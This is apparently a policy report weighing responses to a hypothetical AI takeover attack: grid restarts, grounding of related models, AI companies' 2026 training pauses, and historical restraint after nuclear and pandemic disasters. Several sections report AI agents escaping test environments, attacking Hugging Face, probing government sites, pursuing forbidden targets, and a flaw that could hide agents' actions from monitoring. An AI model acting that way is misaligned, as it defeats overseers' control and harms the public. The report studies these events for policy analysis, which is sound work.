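The past cases are a fairly good guide to the second step, since the physics of a black start is the same whoever caused the blackout. They become a poor guide once an outage lasts more than a day or so. Spain and Portugal restored power before most emergency fuel had run out. Batteries at substations and telephone masts often last only hours, and without them operators lose the instrument readings and voice contact they need for a restart. A grid that had been without power for a week would be harder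 to restart than one that failed that morning, and nobody has measured how long a restart on this scale would take after such a delay.

Steps 5 to 7 have almost no precedent. In the Ukrainian, Maersk and Colonial cases, the attackers largely left the repair crews alone after doing their damage, and the victims could always buy clean computers and telephone people they could trust. Engineers have never rebuilt a country's networks while an intelligent attacker was still inside them, so any date an official promised for reconnecting the provider would be a guess.

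## Whether related AI models would be taken out of service

The agent in the ten-day attack ran at one cloud provider, but its developer would probably have other customers. Copies might be scheduling surgeries in hospitals or writing software for banks, and a successor might already be in training. None of these has attacked anyone, so officials have to decide whether people can keep using them.

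A *sibling model* shares weights, training data or training methods with the model that attempted the takeover. *Grounding* a family of models means taking all of them out of service until somebody has found and fixed the cause, as regulators do with aircraft.

### How closely models are related

An attack by one model is evidence about its siblings because the cause may be something they share. The evidence is usually strongest for the models at the top of this list:

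1. Copies have the same weights, so they all have any fault that lies in the weights. Whether the fault shows depends on each copy's instructions and safeguards.
2. Fine-tuned versions are copies that someone has trained a little further, perhaps on medical records. The extra training may hide a fault without removing it.
3. Successors have new weights, but the same company usually trains them with similar data, tasks and rewards.
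4. Some models have learned from the attacker's answers, which other developers can use as cheap training material.
5. Rivals' models may have nothing in common with the attacker except similar training methods.

A model trained on another model's answers can pick up traits that don't appear in those answers. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behavior spread in a similar way, but the effect largely disappeared when the two models had started from different base models. A model that was trained on the attacker's answers and shares its base model could therefore be more closely related to the attacker than a successor would be.

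Two related models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, took part in the July attack on Hugging Face. But related models don't always behave alike, and OpenAI's newer models have behaved both worse and better than its older ones. In July, OpenAI described a new model that often kept looking for ways out of its test environment, where previous models had stopped and returned to the user. OpenAI's next major model, Astra, did better on a test based on the Hugging Face attack. Without the safeguards used in public products, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Because OpenAI designed the test itself and based it on that one attack, Astra's score is weaker evidence of how it would behave when faced with a different temptation.

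Models from rival companies Anthropic, Meta and Google have also broken into outside systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Part of the explanation is that companies were testing their models' hacking skills, and some of them had connected the tests to the internet by mistake. The intrusions are therefore weaker evidence of an industry-wide cause than they might seem. Of the incidents known by mid-August, only OpenAI's involved a model escaping a closed test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

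### Estimating a sibling's risk

Suppose investigators think the attack is equally likely to have had a shared cause, such as a training method, or a one-off cause, such as a corrupted file in one training run. Suppose also that a related model has a 90% chance of having the fault if the cause is shared and a 10% chance if it is a one-off. The related model's overall chance of having the fault is then 50%.

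Passing a weak safety test barely lowers the chance that a sibling model is faulty. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 siblings are faulty, and that faulty models pass the test 80% of the time and sound ones 95%. Then 400 faulty models and 475 sound ones would pass, so about 46% of the models that passed would be faulty. If only 5% of faulty models could pass, that share would fall to 5%.

Evidence about the cause can change the estimate much more. If a thorough examination found the same fault in another sibling, the chance of a shared cause would rise from 50% to 90%, and the risk for each remaining sibling would rise to 82%.

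Suppose that a related model, if faulty, has a 1% chance each month of starting an attack that costs $600 billion, the middle estimate for the ten-day attack. The expected harm from a faulty model is then $6 billion a month. If taking the model out of service costs its users $1.5 billion a month, officials should do so whenever the chance that it is faulty is above 25%.

| What officials learn | Risk that the sibling is faulty | Expected harm per month | Ground it? |
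|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | $3.0 billion | Yes |
| It passes the weak test | 46% | $2.7 billion | Yes |
| Another sibling has the fault | 82% | $4.9 billion | Yes |
| Another sibling is sound | 18% | $1.1 billion | No |
| The cause was shared | 90% | $5.4 billion | Yes |
| The cause was a one-off | 10% | $0.6 billion | No |

These inputs are invented, and the monthly chance of an attack is the hardest to estimate. But a company that wants its model back in service has a reason to offer a passed test instead of finding the cause, because testing is quicker and the cause might count against the model.

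### Three aircraft groundings

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, went back into service before anyone knew what was wrong with it. One broke up near the Italian island of Elba in January 1954, killing all 35 people aboard, and the airline BOAC grounded its other Comets. Engineers suspected a fire but made dozens of changes to cover every cause they thought likely. Comets were carrying passengers again on March 23. On April 8, another one broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

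After the second crash, engineers put a whole Comet cabin in a tank and pumped water in and out to imitate the pressure changes of thousands of flights. The cabin eventually split open from metal fatigue, which none of the earlier changes had addressed. Airlines did not carry passengers in Comets again until a redesigned version entered service in 1958.

The grounding of the DC-10 was much shorter because investigators soon found a likely cause. In May 1979, an engine tore off a DC-10 as it left Chicago, and the crash killed 273 people. Inspectors found damage to the engine mountings of other DC-10s, and on June 6 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded all 138 DC-10s registered in the country. Investigators traced the damage to a maintenance shortcut at some airlines, which used a forklift to remove an engine and its mounting in one piece. The FAA lifted the grounding after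 37 days. The aircraft most at risk were those that mechanics had serviced this way. An investigation of an AI might similarly find that the models at risk are those trained on a particular set of tasks, whichever company made them.

The FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after a fatal crash, even though it expected more. In October 2018, a MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people, after software repeatedly pushed its nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The FAA told airlines how pilots should respond and allowed flights to continue while Boeing changed the software. That December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or one every two or three years. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people. A congressional committee published the analysis in December 2019.

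China grounded the MAX the next day and the United States two days after that. American airlines could not fly it again until the FAA approved it 20 months later, in November 2020. In the terms of the worked example, the second crash made a shared cause much more likely. But the FAA had good evidence of a shared cause before the second crash, and seems to have thought the risk acceptable for the few months Boeing needed to fix the problem.

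### Why AI is harder to ground

Aircraft investigators can examine wreckage and flight recorders, and they can test parts until they break. After the attack on Hugging Face, investigators had most of the agents' written reasoning, which was something like a flight recorder. They could use it to work out what the agents were trying to achieve, but not which feature of the models' training a developer would have to change. Without knowing that, nobody can say which related models are affected or whether a repair has worked.

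A national aviation regulator can ground an aircraft type with one order, and it knows where the aircraft are. The 387 Boeing 737 MAXs in service in March 2019 each had a registration number. No AI regulator has comparable powers or a comparable list of models in use. The nearest equivalent is a US government order in June 2026 that led Anthropic to shut off two models worldwide, but it relied on export law and depended on Anthropic controlling the computers that ran them.

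Airlines could also replace many of their grounded aircraft with other types, which did not have the MAX's software. A hospital that switches to another company's AI may still get a related model, though a less closely related one. An older model from the same company might be safer because it is less capable, but the company may have trained it in the same way.

### The pauses of 2026

AI developers paused some of their own work several times in 2026. None of these pauses followed a takeover attempt, and nobody is known to have died in the incidents that prompted them, so they are only a rough guide to what companies would do after such an attempt.

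| Company | When | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Late July | Research use of its leading models with code or internet tools | Work that met new controls |
| OpenAI | Two weeks after the July attack | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs |
| OpenAI | Until August 28 | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Preparations to release Astra |
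| Anthropic | August, for several weeks | Some training, outside hacking tests and new product features | Sales of Claude |
| OpenAI | September 20 to October 1 | Training, evaluation and internal tool use of its most capable models | Public products |
| OpenAI | From September 28 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic | November to at least January | Pretraining of its next model | Sales of existing models |

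All of these measures affected development, testing or new releases, and none withdrew a model that customers were already using. Boeing, by contrast, kept building MAXs for about ten months after regulators stopped airlines from flying them.

OpenAI had reason to concentrate on its laboratories, since the July attack came from models running there with reduced safeguards, and it believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. That reasoning would not apply to the ten-day attack, in which the attacker is a product that customers have bought.

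### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI announced its first training pause on August 18, after the pause had ended. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. The pause lasted two weeks, but OpenAI gave no exact dates. A significant number of other projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems. The company had also begun monitoring much more of its models' activity, which added roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored work needed.

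OpenAI slowed work on Astra because of its hacking abilities, although the model was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this could be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its models for that reason. The slowdown was brief. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra on August 28 and released GPT-6 Astra on September 3.

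GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already earning money, apparently stayed in service throughout, although it had taken part in the attack. The outside investigators used it in August to sort through the records. OpenAI was much stricter with the related, unreleased model that had done most of the damage, and locked away its weights.

### The September pause and its dates

News reports disagree about when OpenAI's next pause began. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's report, which dates the incident that led to the pause to September 20. An agent in a training run got past the internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, later decided on a wider pause, and does not plan to resume training that model. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also dates the incident to September 20.

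An Associated Press story, published in the Los Angeles Times as *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, instead dates the decision to Friday, September 25, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the internet breach to September 2.

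September 2 is almost certainly a misprint. According to The Tribune, OpenAI resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the pause began by the company's own count. That puts the start at September 20, whereas a pause from September 2 would have lasted 29 days. The other two dates may both be right if the affected run stopped on September 20 and most other work didn't stop until September 25. Most of OpenAI's advanced training would then have been idle for about six days.

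OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune quotes the company as saying that some agents escaped their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, using flaws nobody had known about. OpenAI fixed the flaws it found and barred internet access during the training of its leading models. The repairs are useful, but they mostly make it harder for a model to get out, and give less assurance that it won't try. The Comet's engineers also fixed everything they could think of, though OpenAI had AI agents that could search for weaknesses its staff had missed.

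The public learned of the restart on October 23, three weeks after it happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. OpenAI decided for itself when to resume training, whereas a regulator decides when a grounded aircraft can fly again.

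On September 28, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorized behavior, according to KTVU. GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor was the model that had made no attempts on forbidden targets in OpenAI's test, so one model's good result did not reliably predict how the next would behave.

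### Anthropic's partial halts

Anthropic's first halt came after its own models took unauthorized actions during tests. In an August 31 post, the company said it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. Making their return depend on these criteria is closer to aviation practice than setting a fixed length for the pause.

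Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the changes of pace at the two companies were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. He thought serious preventative controls were still missing. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but withdrew that commitment in February 2026.

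On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay. The company had postponed its next model's *pretraining*, the early stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, from November until at least January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's statement that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft.

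The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models. It had continued to release models in the months before the pause, including updates to its most advanced ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Under another of Amodei's measures, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. The delay would give staff a little time to find any hidden fault in the new model before it helped to build the next one. Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), which attributes the shorter period to pressure from investors and competitors. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that Anthropic and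 OpenAI have acknowledged the competitive disadvantages of slowing down.

### Open weights, hospitals and rivals

A developer can't take a model out of service once it has published the weights. Anyone may have downloaded a copy, fine-tuned it and sold it under another name, so a hospital may not know which model its software supplier uses. Governments could order large cloud companies to stop running the model, which would probably stop most of its commercial use, but copies on private machines would keep working.

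Taking a model out of service would also hurt people who depend on it. If a hospital uses an AI for scheduling and has cut the staff who used to do it, suddenly losing the AI could delay operations. Officials could reduce the harm by letting the model answer questions but not take actions, much as OpenAI's September pause applied specifically to tool use.

In the worked example, a sibling with a 50% risk causes $3 billion of expected harm a month if it stays in full service, and grounding it costs $1.5 billion. Suppose that removing its tools makes an attack 20 times less likely and costs users half as much as grounding it. The total is then $0.9 billion a month, with $0.75 billion in lost services and $0.15 billion in expected harm. Removing the tools is therefore better than either grounding the model or leaving it in full service, provided that it can't easily persuade people to act for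 it.

People defending computer networks would have a harder time, because they need AI that can act. *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All* (Pueyo, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's advice that defenders should have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines before an incident, because safety restrictions on hosted models had blocked Hugging Face's own investigation in July. Taking hosted models out of service would leave unprepared defenders in the same position. Published weights make it nearly impossible to take every model out of service, but they also give defenders something to use if only some models are withdrawn.

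Taking a model out of service would achieve less if rival companies' models kept running. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so most of the model's customers could find a similar one elsewhere. That would be a good outcome if the cause of the takeover attempt was specific to one company. But if the cause lay in training methods that every company uses, customers would have moved from a model under investigation to one that nobody was examining.

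After the ten-day attack, the company would probably have to withdraw the agent within hours, and the versions fine-tuned from it soon afterward. Its successors might not be released for weeks or months. The evidence from 2026 suggests that rivals' models would stay on sale unless one of them attacked too, or investigators traced the fault to a method they shared.

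## How long restraint has lasted after earlier technological disasters

Regulators usually lift an aircraft grounding once they accept a repair. When a government restricts a whole technology, there may be no equivalent repair, and such restrictions have lasted from three years to almost forty. Most of the evidence comes from nuclear power and virus research, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

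Governments can respond to a technological disaster by banning or pausing the technology, letting it continue under safety standards, or spending money to prepare for the next disaster. Spending on preparedness competes with restraint for political attention, but it isn't a form of restraint because it places no burden on the technology's makers.

### Nuclear bans and how they ended

Italy had four reactors when Chernobyl exploded in April 1986. On November 8, 1987, Italians voted in three referendums that led the country to give up nuclear power, according to Révolution Énergétique's *L'Italie veut relancer le nucléaire, mais tout est à refaire* (2025). Silvio Berlusconi's government passed a law in 2009 to bring nuclear power back, but voters rejected it again in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident in Japan.

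The Italian Senate approved a return to nuclear power on September 23, 2026, by 81 votes to 51. The law authorizes no reactors, and Italy still has no permanent store for its old nuclear waste (Los Angeles Times' *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (2026)). In a June poll cited by The Straits Times' *Italian Parliament backs Meloni’s plan to restart nuclear power*, 51% of Italians supported a restart, but most opposed a plant near their homes. Italy's policy against nuclear power therefore lasted 39 years, although it might have ended much sooner without a second accident.

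Germany's government and its nuclear plant operators agreed on June 11, 2001 to phase out nuclear power, as Money.pl's *Niemcy popełniły błąd. Żałują decyzji sprzed 25 lat. "Nieodwracalna"* (2026) recalls, though people often describe the exit as a reaction to the 2011 Fukushima accident. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed that decision within days of the accident. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, during an energy crisis.

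Chancellor Friedrich Merz called Germany's exit from nuclear power a serious strategic mistake in January 2026. A restart is still unlikely because of the cost and the technical and regulatory obstacles, according to ERR's *Merzi sõnul oli tuumajaamade sulgemine suur viga*. But that June, a group of former plant managers told the government that a restart was technically feasible (World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026)). The ban remains in force without the chancellor's support, partly because a closed plant is hard to reopen.

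Japan had more electricity to replace. Its reactors went offline over the year after Fukushima, and from September 2013 none ran for almost two years. In 2014 the government adopted a policy of minimizing its dependence on nuclear power. It dropped that policy in February 2025, citing the electricity that AI data centers would need. *Japan’s Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026) lists 15 reactors back in service, including one at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the first restarted by TEPCO, the company that ran Fukushima. According to The Japan News' *Restarted Reactor Key Milestone in Japan Energy Policy* (2026), the government wants nuclear power to supply 20% of the country's energy by fiscal 2040, up from less than 10%, which would mean restarting most of its 33 reactors.

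Ukraine had the worst nuclear accident but the shortest ban on new plants. The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown* describes how protests led parliament to declare a five-year moratorium in 1990. Parliament lifted it in 1993, when the newly independent country was severely short of energy. Chernobyl's undamaged reactors also restarted after the accident, and the last one ran until December 2000.

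### What Three Mile Island did not cause

The decades-long pause in American reactor orders, longer than any of these pauses, began before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Utilities placed their last order in 1978, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

*Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, by Koomey and Nathan Hultman, finds that US utilities had already made about 40% of all their reactor cancellations before 1979. Electricity demand had grown by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, then slowed to around 3%. Utilities usually aimed for 15–20% more capacity than they needed at peak times, but from 1975 to 1984 they had 30–41% more. Interest rates reached about 20% around the time of the accident, which made any large construction project expensive to finance. Reactor costs also rose in France,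 Germany and the UK, where no comparable accident had happened.

Koomey accepts that the accident raised costs and caused delays at plants already under construction. The accident also kept Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor offline until 1985, according to Physics Today. That reactor closed in 2019, and Microsoft has since signed a deal to support its planned restart (Energy Monitor (2026)). But some of the halt in reactor orders would probably have happened without the accident, so attributing all of it to the accident overstates its effect. The same mistake would be easy to make with AI if a failed takeover attempt happened just as investors were losing interest.

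### Measuring Chernobyl's effect

In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) tried to measure how much Chernobyl slowed reactor building. They compared the average yearly change in operating reactors before and after the accident in the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. In the simplest version, the average fell by 0.3 reactors per country. The drop was 0.7 in the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985 and close to zero in the other 19. When they adjusted for income or for each country's earlier trend, the average in non-democracies also fell, by about 0.3, but the drop in democracies was still much larger.

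Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) quotes the paper's estimate that Chernobyl left the world with 389 fewer reactors. That figure appears to be the drop of 0.3 reactors per country per year, multiplied by 34 countries and 38 years. If so, it assumes that countries would otherwise have kept building at the old rate until 2024. The paper's two other estimates for all countries, 0.6 and 0.7 a year, would give about 790 and 880 by the same method, and 880 is twice the number of reactors operating today.

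The study has no unaffected group for comparison, because every country heard about Chernobyl at the same time. Anything else that changed in the mid-1980s, such as the collapse in oil prices, could explain part of the drop. Counting operating reactors also makes the American decline look later than it was. A plant that opened in 1985 might have been ordered in 1973. Since utilities cancelled everything they ordered after that year, the US total was bound to stop growing once the older orders were finished, even without Chernobyl.

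The evidence on politics is more convincing. British coal miners' unions sponsored some Labour members of parliament, and coal competed with nuclear power. In the first few months after Chernobyl, these members spoke against nuclear power about as often as their colleagues. From 1987 until the data ended in 1989, they did so far more often. The surge of Chernobyl stories in British newspapers had lasted about 30 days.

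Donations from fossil fuel companies became linked to votes against nuclear power in the US Congress only after the accident. The link weakened over later elections but persisted. Some donors may have been rewarding politicians who were already changing their minds. Still, both cases suggest that an accident can affect policy long after the public has lost interest, if an organized group gains by bringing it up.

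With few new nuclear plants opening during the slowdown, democracies kept old ones running, and the average age of their reactors rose by almost four years relative to reactors elsewhere. Older reactors have more accidents, and newer designs are much less likely to melt down. A halt on new AI models could similarly keep older, less safe models in use, though newer AI models may be more dangerous.

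### Safety standards after the accidents

Safety rules have often outlasted bans. After Three Mile Island, the US regulator required better training and emergency plans, and the industry set up its own inspection body. After Chernobyl, engineers modified every reactor of the same type, and GZERO Media (2026) reports that countries installed systems that shut reactors down faster. Governments also agreed to notify each other promptly of accidents.

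Japan's stricter 2013 rules still cost companies a great deal. They require stronger protection against earthquakes and tsunamis, and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa now has a seawall 15 meters above sea level (The Japan News' *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Reactor Restarts after Delay* (2026)). TEPCO has spent nearly 1.2 trillion yen, or about $7.4 billion, on safety at the plant since 2011, according to CNA's *Japan restarts operations at world’s largest nuclear plant*. The rules could still block a restart 13 years after they took effect. In September 2026, Chubu Electric withdrew its application to restart two reactors at Hamaoka after falsifying earthquake data, and its president and chairman resigned.

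Standards can also help end a ban. Japan's regulator could approve a restart because it had rules to check a plant against, and Italy's government argues that safer technology has made the 1987 vote obsolete. Once a company has built a seawall to comply with a rule, it saves little by getting the rule repealed, and it may even want the rule to apply to its competitors.

Governments still weaken standards over time, and they can also weaken the regulators who enforce them. In 2023 Japan relaxed a rule that generally limited reactors to 40 years of operation (*Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2025*, 2025). In the United States, Congress began attacking the tougher approach in the 1990s (The Nation, *After Three Mile Island*). President Trump dismissed a member of the nuclear regulator without giving a cause, which raised doubts about the regulator's independence (Lovering, *When Power Becomes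 a Liability*).

### Virus research before and after COVID-19

In October 2014, the US government paused funding for some *gain-of-function* experiments, which could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more infectious or deadly. That summer, government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and a worker had found forgotten vials of smallpox, but nobody had died. The pause lasted until December 2017, when officials replaced it with case-by-case reviews.

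COVID-19 killed at least 15 million people, but no similar pause followed for five years. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written new rules, and to stop funding it in China and other countries without adequate oversight. The order did not bind other governments. Three months later, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that such research continued "largely unfettered" around the world, although they noted that the United States seemed inclined to stop paying for it.

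Scientists still disagree about whether the COVID-19 virus escaped from a laboratory or spread naturally from animals. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a remote chance of a laboratory origin should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments. The arithmetic supports them, since if there were a 20% chance that research caused 15 million deaths, its expected toll would be 3 million. The field is also small and, in their view, has produced little of value.

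But the two explanations imply conflicting remedies. If the virus came from a laboratory, governments should restrict risky research. If it came from animals, they should control the wildlife trade and perhaps study more animal viruses, which could mean more of the kind of research the other side wants to stop. Different people would also be to blame under each explanation, and in the United States opinions about the origin came to follow party loyalties. After that, many people saw a proposal to restrict research as an accusation against scientists rather than a precaution.

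### Preparing for the next pandemic

Member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after three years of negotiation. A committee had approved it the day before by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions (CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*). Countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens. The annex is meant to get samples and data to researchers quickly, and to give the countries that supply them a fair share of any resulting vaccines and drugs.

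Negotiators had hoped to finish in time for the WHO's annual assembly in May 2026, but Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Organization members ask for more time* (2026) reports that they could not settle their main disagreements. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, says the talks will continue into 2027. By then, more than seven years will have passed since the first COVID-19 cases. South Centre (2026), an organization of developing countries, welcomed the extra year but said the talks could have ended sooner if they had started from those countries' proposals.

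Funding for pandemic preparedness also fell short of plans. In September 2021, while Covid-19 was still killing thousands of people a day, the White House proposed spending $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, but Congress never passed the package. The WHO and the World Bank estimated that the world needed another $10.5 billion a year in international funding, but the fund set up for this purpose in 2022 had raised only about $2 billion by the end of 2023. In August 2025, the US health department cancelled 22 vaccine projects worth almost $500 million.

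Pandemic preparedness needs new money every year, unlike a seawall. When it prevents a pandemic, voters see nothing happen, so cutting its budget looks harmless until the next pandemic.

### Why attention fades but some changes last

The economist Anthony Downs described this pattern in *Up and Down with Ecology*, a 1972 essay that introduced the *issue-attention cycle*. At first, only experts worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people become confident that society can solve the problem. They gradually realize how much a solution would cost and what they would have to give up. Interest declines, and attention moves to another issue.

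Downs thought the issue would not return to where it began, because agencies and programs created during the alarm often outlast public attention. This fits the nuclear cases well, since Japan's regulator outlasted the policy of reducing nuclear power. It fits preparedness spending less well, because governments had created few lasting programs before attention moved on.

Downs's cycle explains why attention fades, but not why only some disasters lead to new laws. The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied this in *After Disaster* (1997) and *Lessons of Disaster* (2006). He defines a *focusing event* as a sudden, rare event that harms a particular place or group and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time.

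In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared how Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and Three Mile Island. A community of scientists and engineers used each earthquake to press for better preparation. No group as well organized did this for hurricanes, and Congress concentrated on relief. The *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989 helped end more than a decade of deadlock over an oil spill law, after pictures of dying birds had made the harm obvious. The harm at Three Mile Island was much harder to see, and supporters of nuclear power could claim that the safety systems had worked.

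A focusing event therefore needs people who already have a proposal. *Lessons of Disaster* adds that governments often respond to a disaster by adopting ideas that already existed. Some aviation security measures that followed the September 11 attacks resembled ones that commissions had recommended in the 1990s and airlines had resisted because of cost.

Harm to identifiable places may hold people's interest for longer. In *The electoral consequences of environmental accidents*, Mehic (2023) compared radioactive fallout from Chernobyl with voting in Swedish municipalities. After allowing for earlier opinions about nuclear power, he found that people in areas with more fallout were more likely to vote for the Green Party, which entered parliament in 1988, two years after the accident.

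### Five possible conditions for lasting restraint

Limits on a technology might last longer if the disaster had a clear cause, a substitute is available, a permanent regulator enforces the limits, people lose little by going without the technology, and rivals have little to gain by continuing. The table compares only bans and pauses, so it leaves out the halt in American reactor orders, which began before the accident.

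| Case | How long the limit lasted | Clear cause | Substitute | Permanent regulator | Cheap to go without | Weak rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's nuclear exit, 1987 | 39 years | Yes | Yes | Weak | Yes | Yes |
| Germany's faster exit, 2011 | 15 years so far | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Japan's policy of reducing nuclear power, 2014 | 11 years | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
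| Ukraine's moratorium, 1990 | 3 years | Yes | No | Weak | No | Yes |
| US pause on virus research, 2014 | 3 years | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Virus research after COVID-19 | No US pause for 5 years | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |

These scores are judgments, and six cases can't establish a rule. Substitutes seem to matter most for the nuclear bans. Italy could import electricity and burn gas, while Ukraine in 1993 could hardly pay for fuel. A clear cause may be necessary for a quick response, but it is a poor guide to how long the response will last, because Italy and Ukraine were responding to the same accident and their bans lasted for very different lengths of time. A regulator seems to matter more for keeping standards in force than for keeping a technology out of use.

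The 2014 pause on virus research doesn't fit the idea that restraint lasts when people lose little by it. Most of the public lost nothing, but the researchers who did lose were well organized. No industry stood to gain from continuing the pause, whereas coal miners had gained from opposition to nuclear power. A sixth condition, that some organized group benefits from the limits, may be as important as the other five.

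None of these cases involved intense rivalry between states, so they can't show whether restraint would survive it. A better example is the American submarine *Thresher*, which sank in April 1963, killing 129 people. Stopping submarine construction would have given the Soviet Union an advantage, so the US Navy kept building submarines but introduced much stricter checks on the parts that keep water out. The checks are still in force, and the Navy has never lost a submarine certified under them.

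### The disasters that people forget

Chernobyl and Fukushima are famous partly because they changed policy, so studying only famous disasters makes restraint look more common than it is. In August 1975 the Banqiao dam in China collapsed during a typhoon, and the flooding killed at least 26,000 people. The government kept the scale of the disaster secret for years, and China went on to build more large dams than any other country.

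A flu pandemic in 1977 killed an estimated 700,000 people. The virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950, so many scientists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. The pandemic led to no ban on flu research, and few people outside the field have heard of it. A fair test of how long restraint lasts would start with a list of all disasters above a certain size and then look at what governments did after each one. Birkland's studies come closer to this than a comparison of nuclear accidents does, but they mostly cover one country.

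### How a failed AI takeover attempt would score

The ten-day attack would only partly meet the first condition. If the agents' records survived, investigators could probably show that an AI was responsible, but they might not find out which part of its training was to blame. Companies could use that uncertainty much as both sides used the uncertainty about COVID-19. If the records were lost, people could argue indefinitely about whether hackers had been behind the attack.

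Whether substitutes exist and how much a restriction costs depend on what governments limit. Withdrawing AI that hospitals and banks already use would be like closing Japan's reactors, because customers would miss the service at once and could show how much losing it cost them. Refusing to build a more powerful model is more like not ordering a new reactor, since nobody depends on it yet. However, investors and governments would be giving up gains they expect to be very large, while utilities that had too many power stations in 1980 gave up no such gains by not ordering reactors.

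No AI regulator yet has the powers of a nuclear authority. A government could create one after the attack, as Japan did after Fukushima, but it would need inspectors who understood the technology and did not want to return to AI companies. The standards it wrote might well last for decades. A company that could show it met them might also use them to argue for resuming development.

Rivalry would be the biggest obstacle to lasting restraint after a failed takeover attempt. Italy lost no military advantage to France by closing its reactors, whereas many American officials believe that the country with the best AI could dominate the others. Rival companies would also have more mixed interests than the coal miners did, because a company whose model had behaved well would gain from a ban on the model that attacked but lose from a ban on all models. Workers who fear that AI will replace them have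 a steadier interest in broad limits, and might keep bringing up the attack after news coverage had ended.

If the United States and China kept competing, the most likely outcome would resemble the Navy's response to the loss of the *Thresher*, with stricter checks but no long halt. Businesses would probably get most of their AI back within a year or two, and sooner if they had no staff left who could do the work. A halt on more powerful models could last longer if both countries joined it, but no earlier accident has led two rivals to give up a technology that each expected to be decisive.

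## Public anger and political response after an AI-caused disaster

Whether governments imposed limits on AI after the ten-day attack would depend on what voters and officials concluded in the first few weeks. They could be furious about the attack and still blame the wrong thing for it.

### Eight conditions for an effective warning

A 2026 essay on warning shots for existential risk from AI lists eight conditions an event would have to meet to lead to effective action against superintelligence. Its authors want to halt the development of more powerful AI immediately, and wrote the essay partly to persuade people not to wait for a disaster.

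1. Likely: the event has to actually happen.
2. Timely: it happens while people can still prevent something worse.
3. Visceral: it makes a strong impression.
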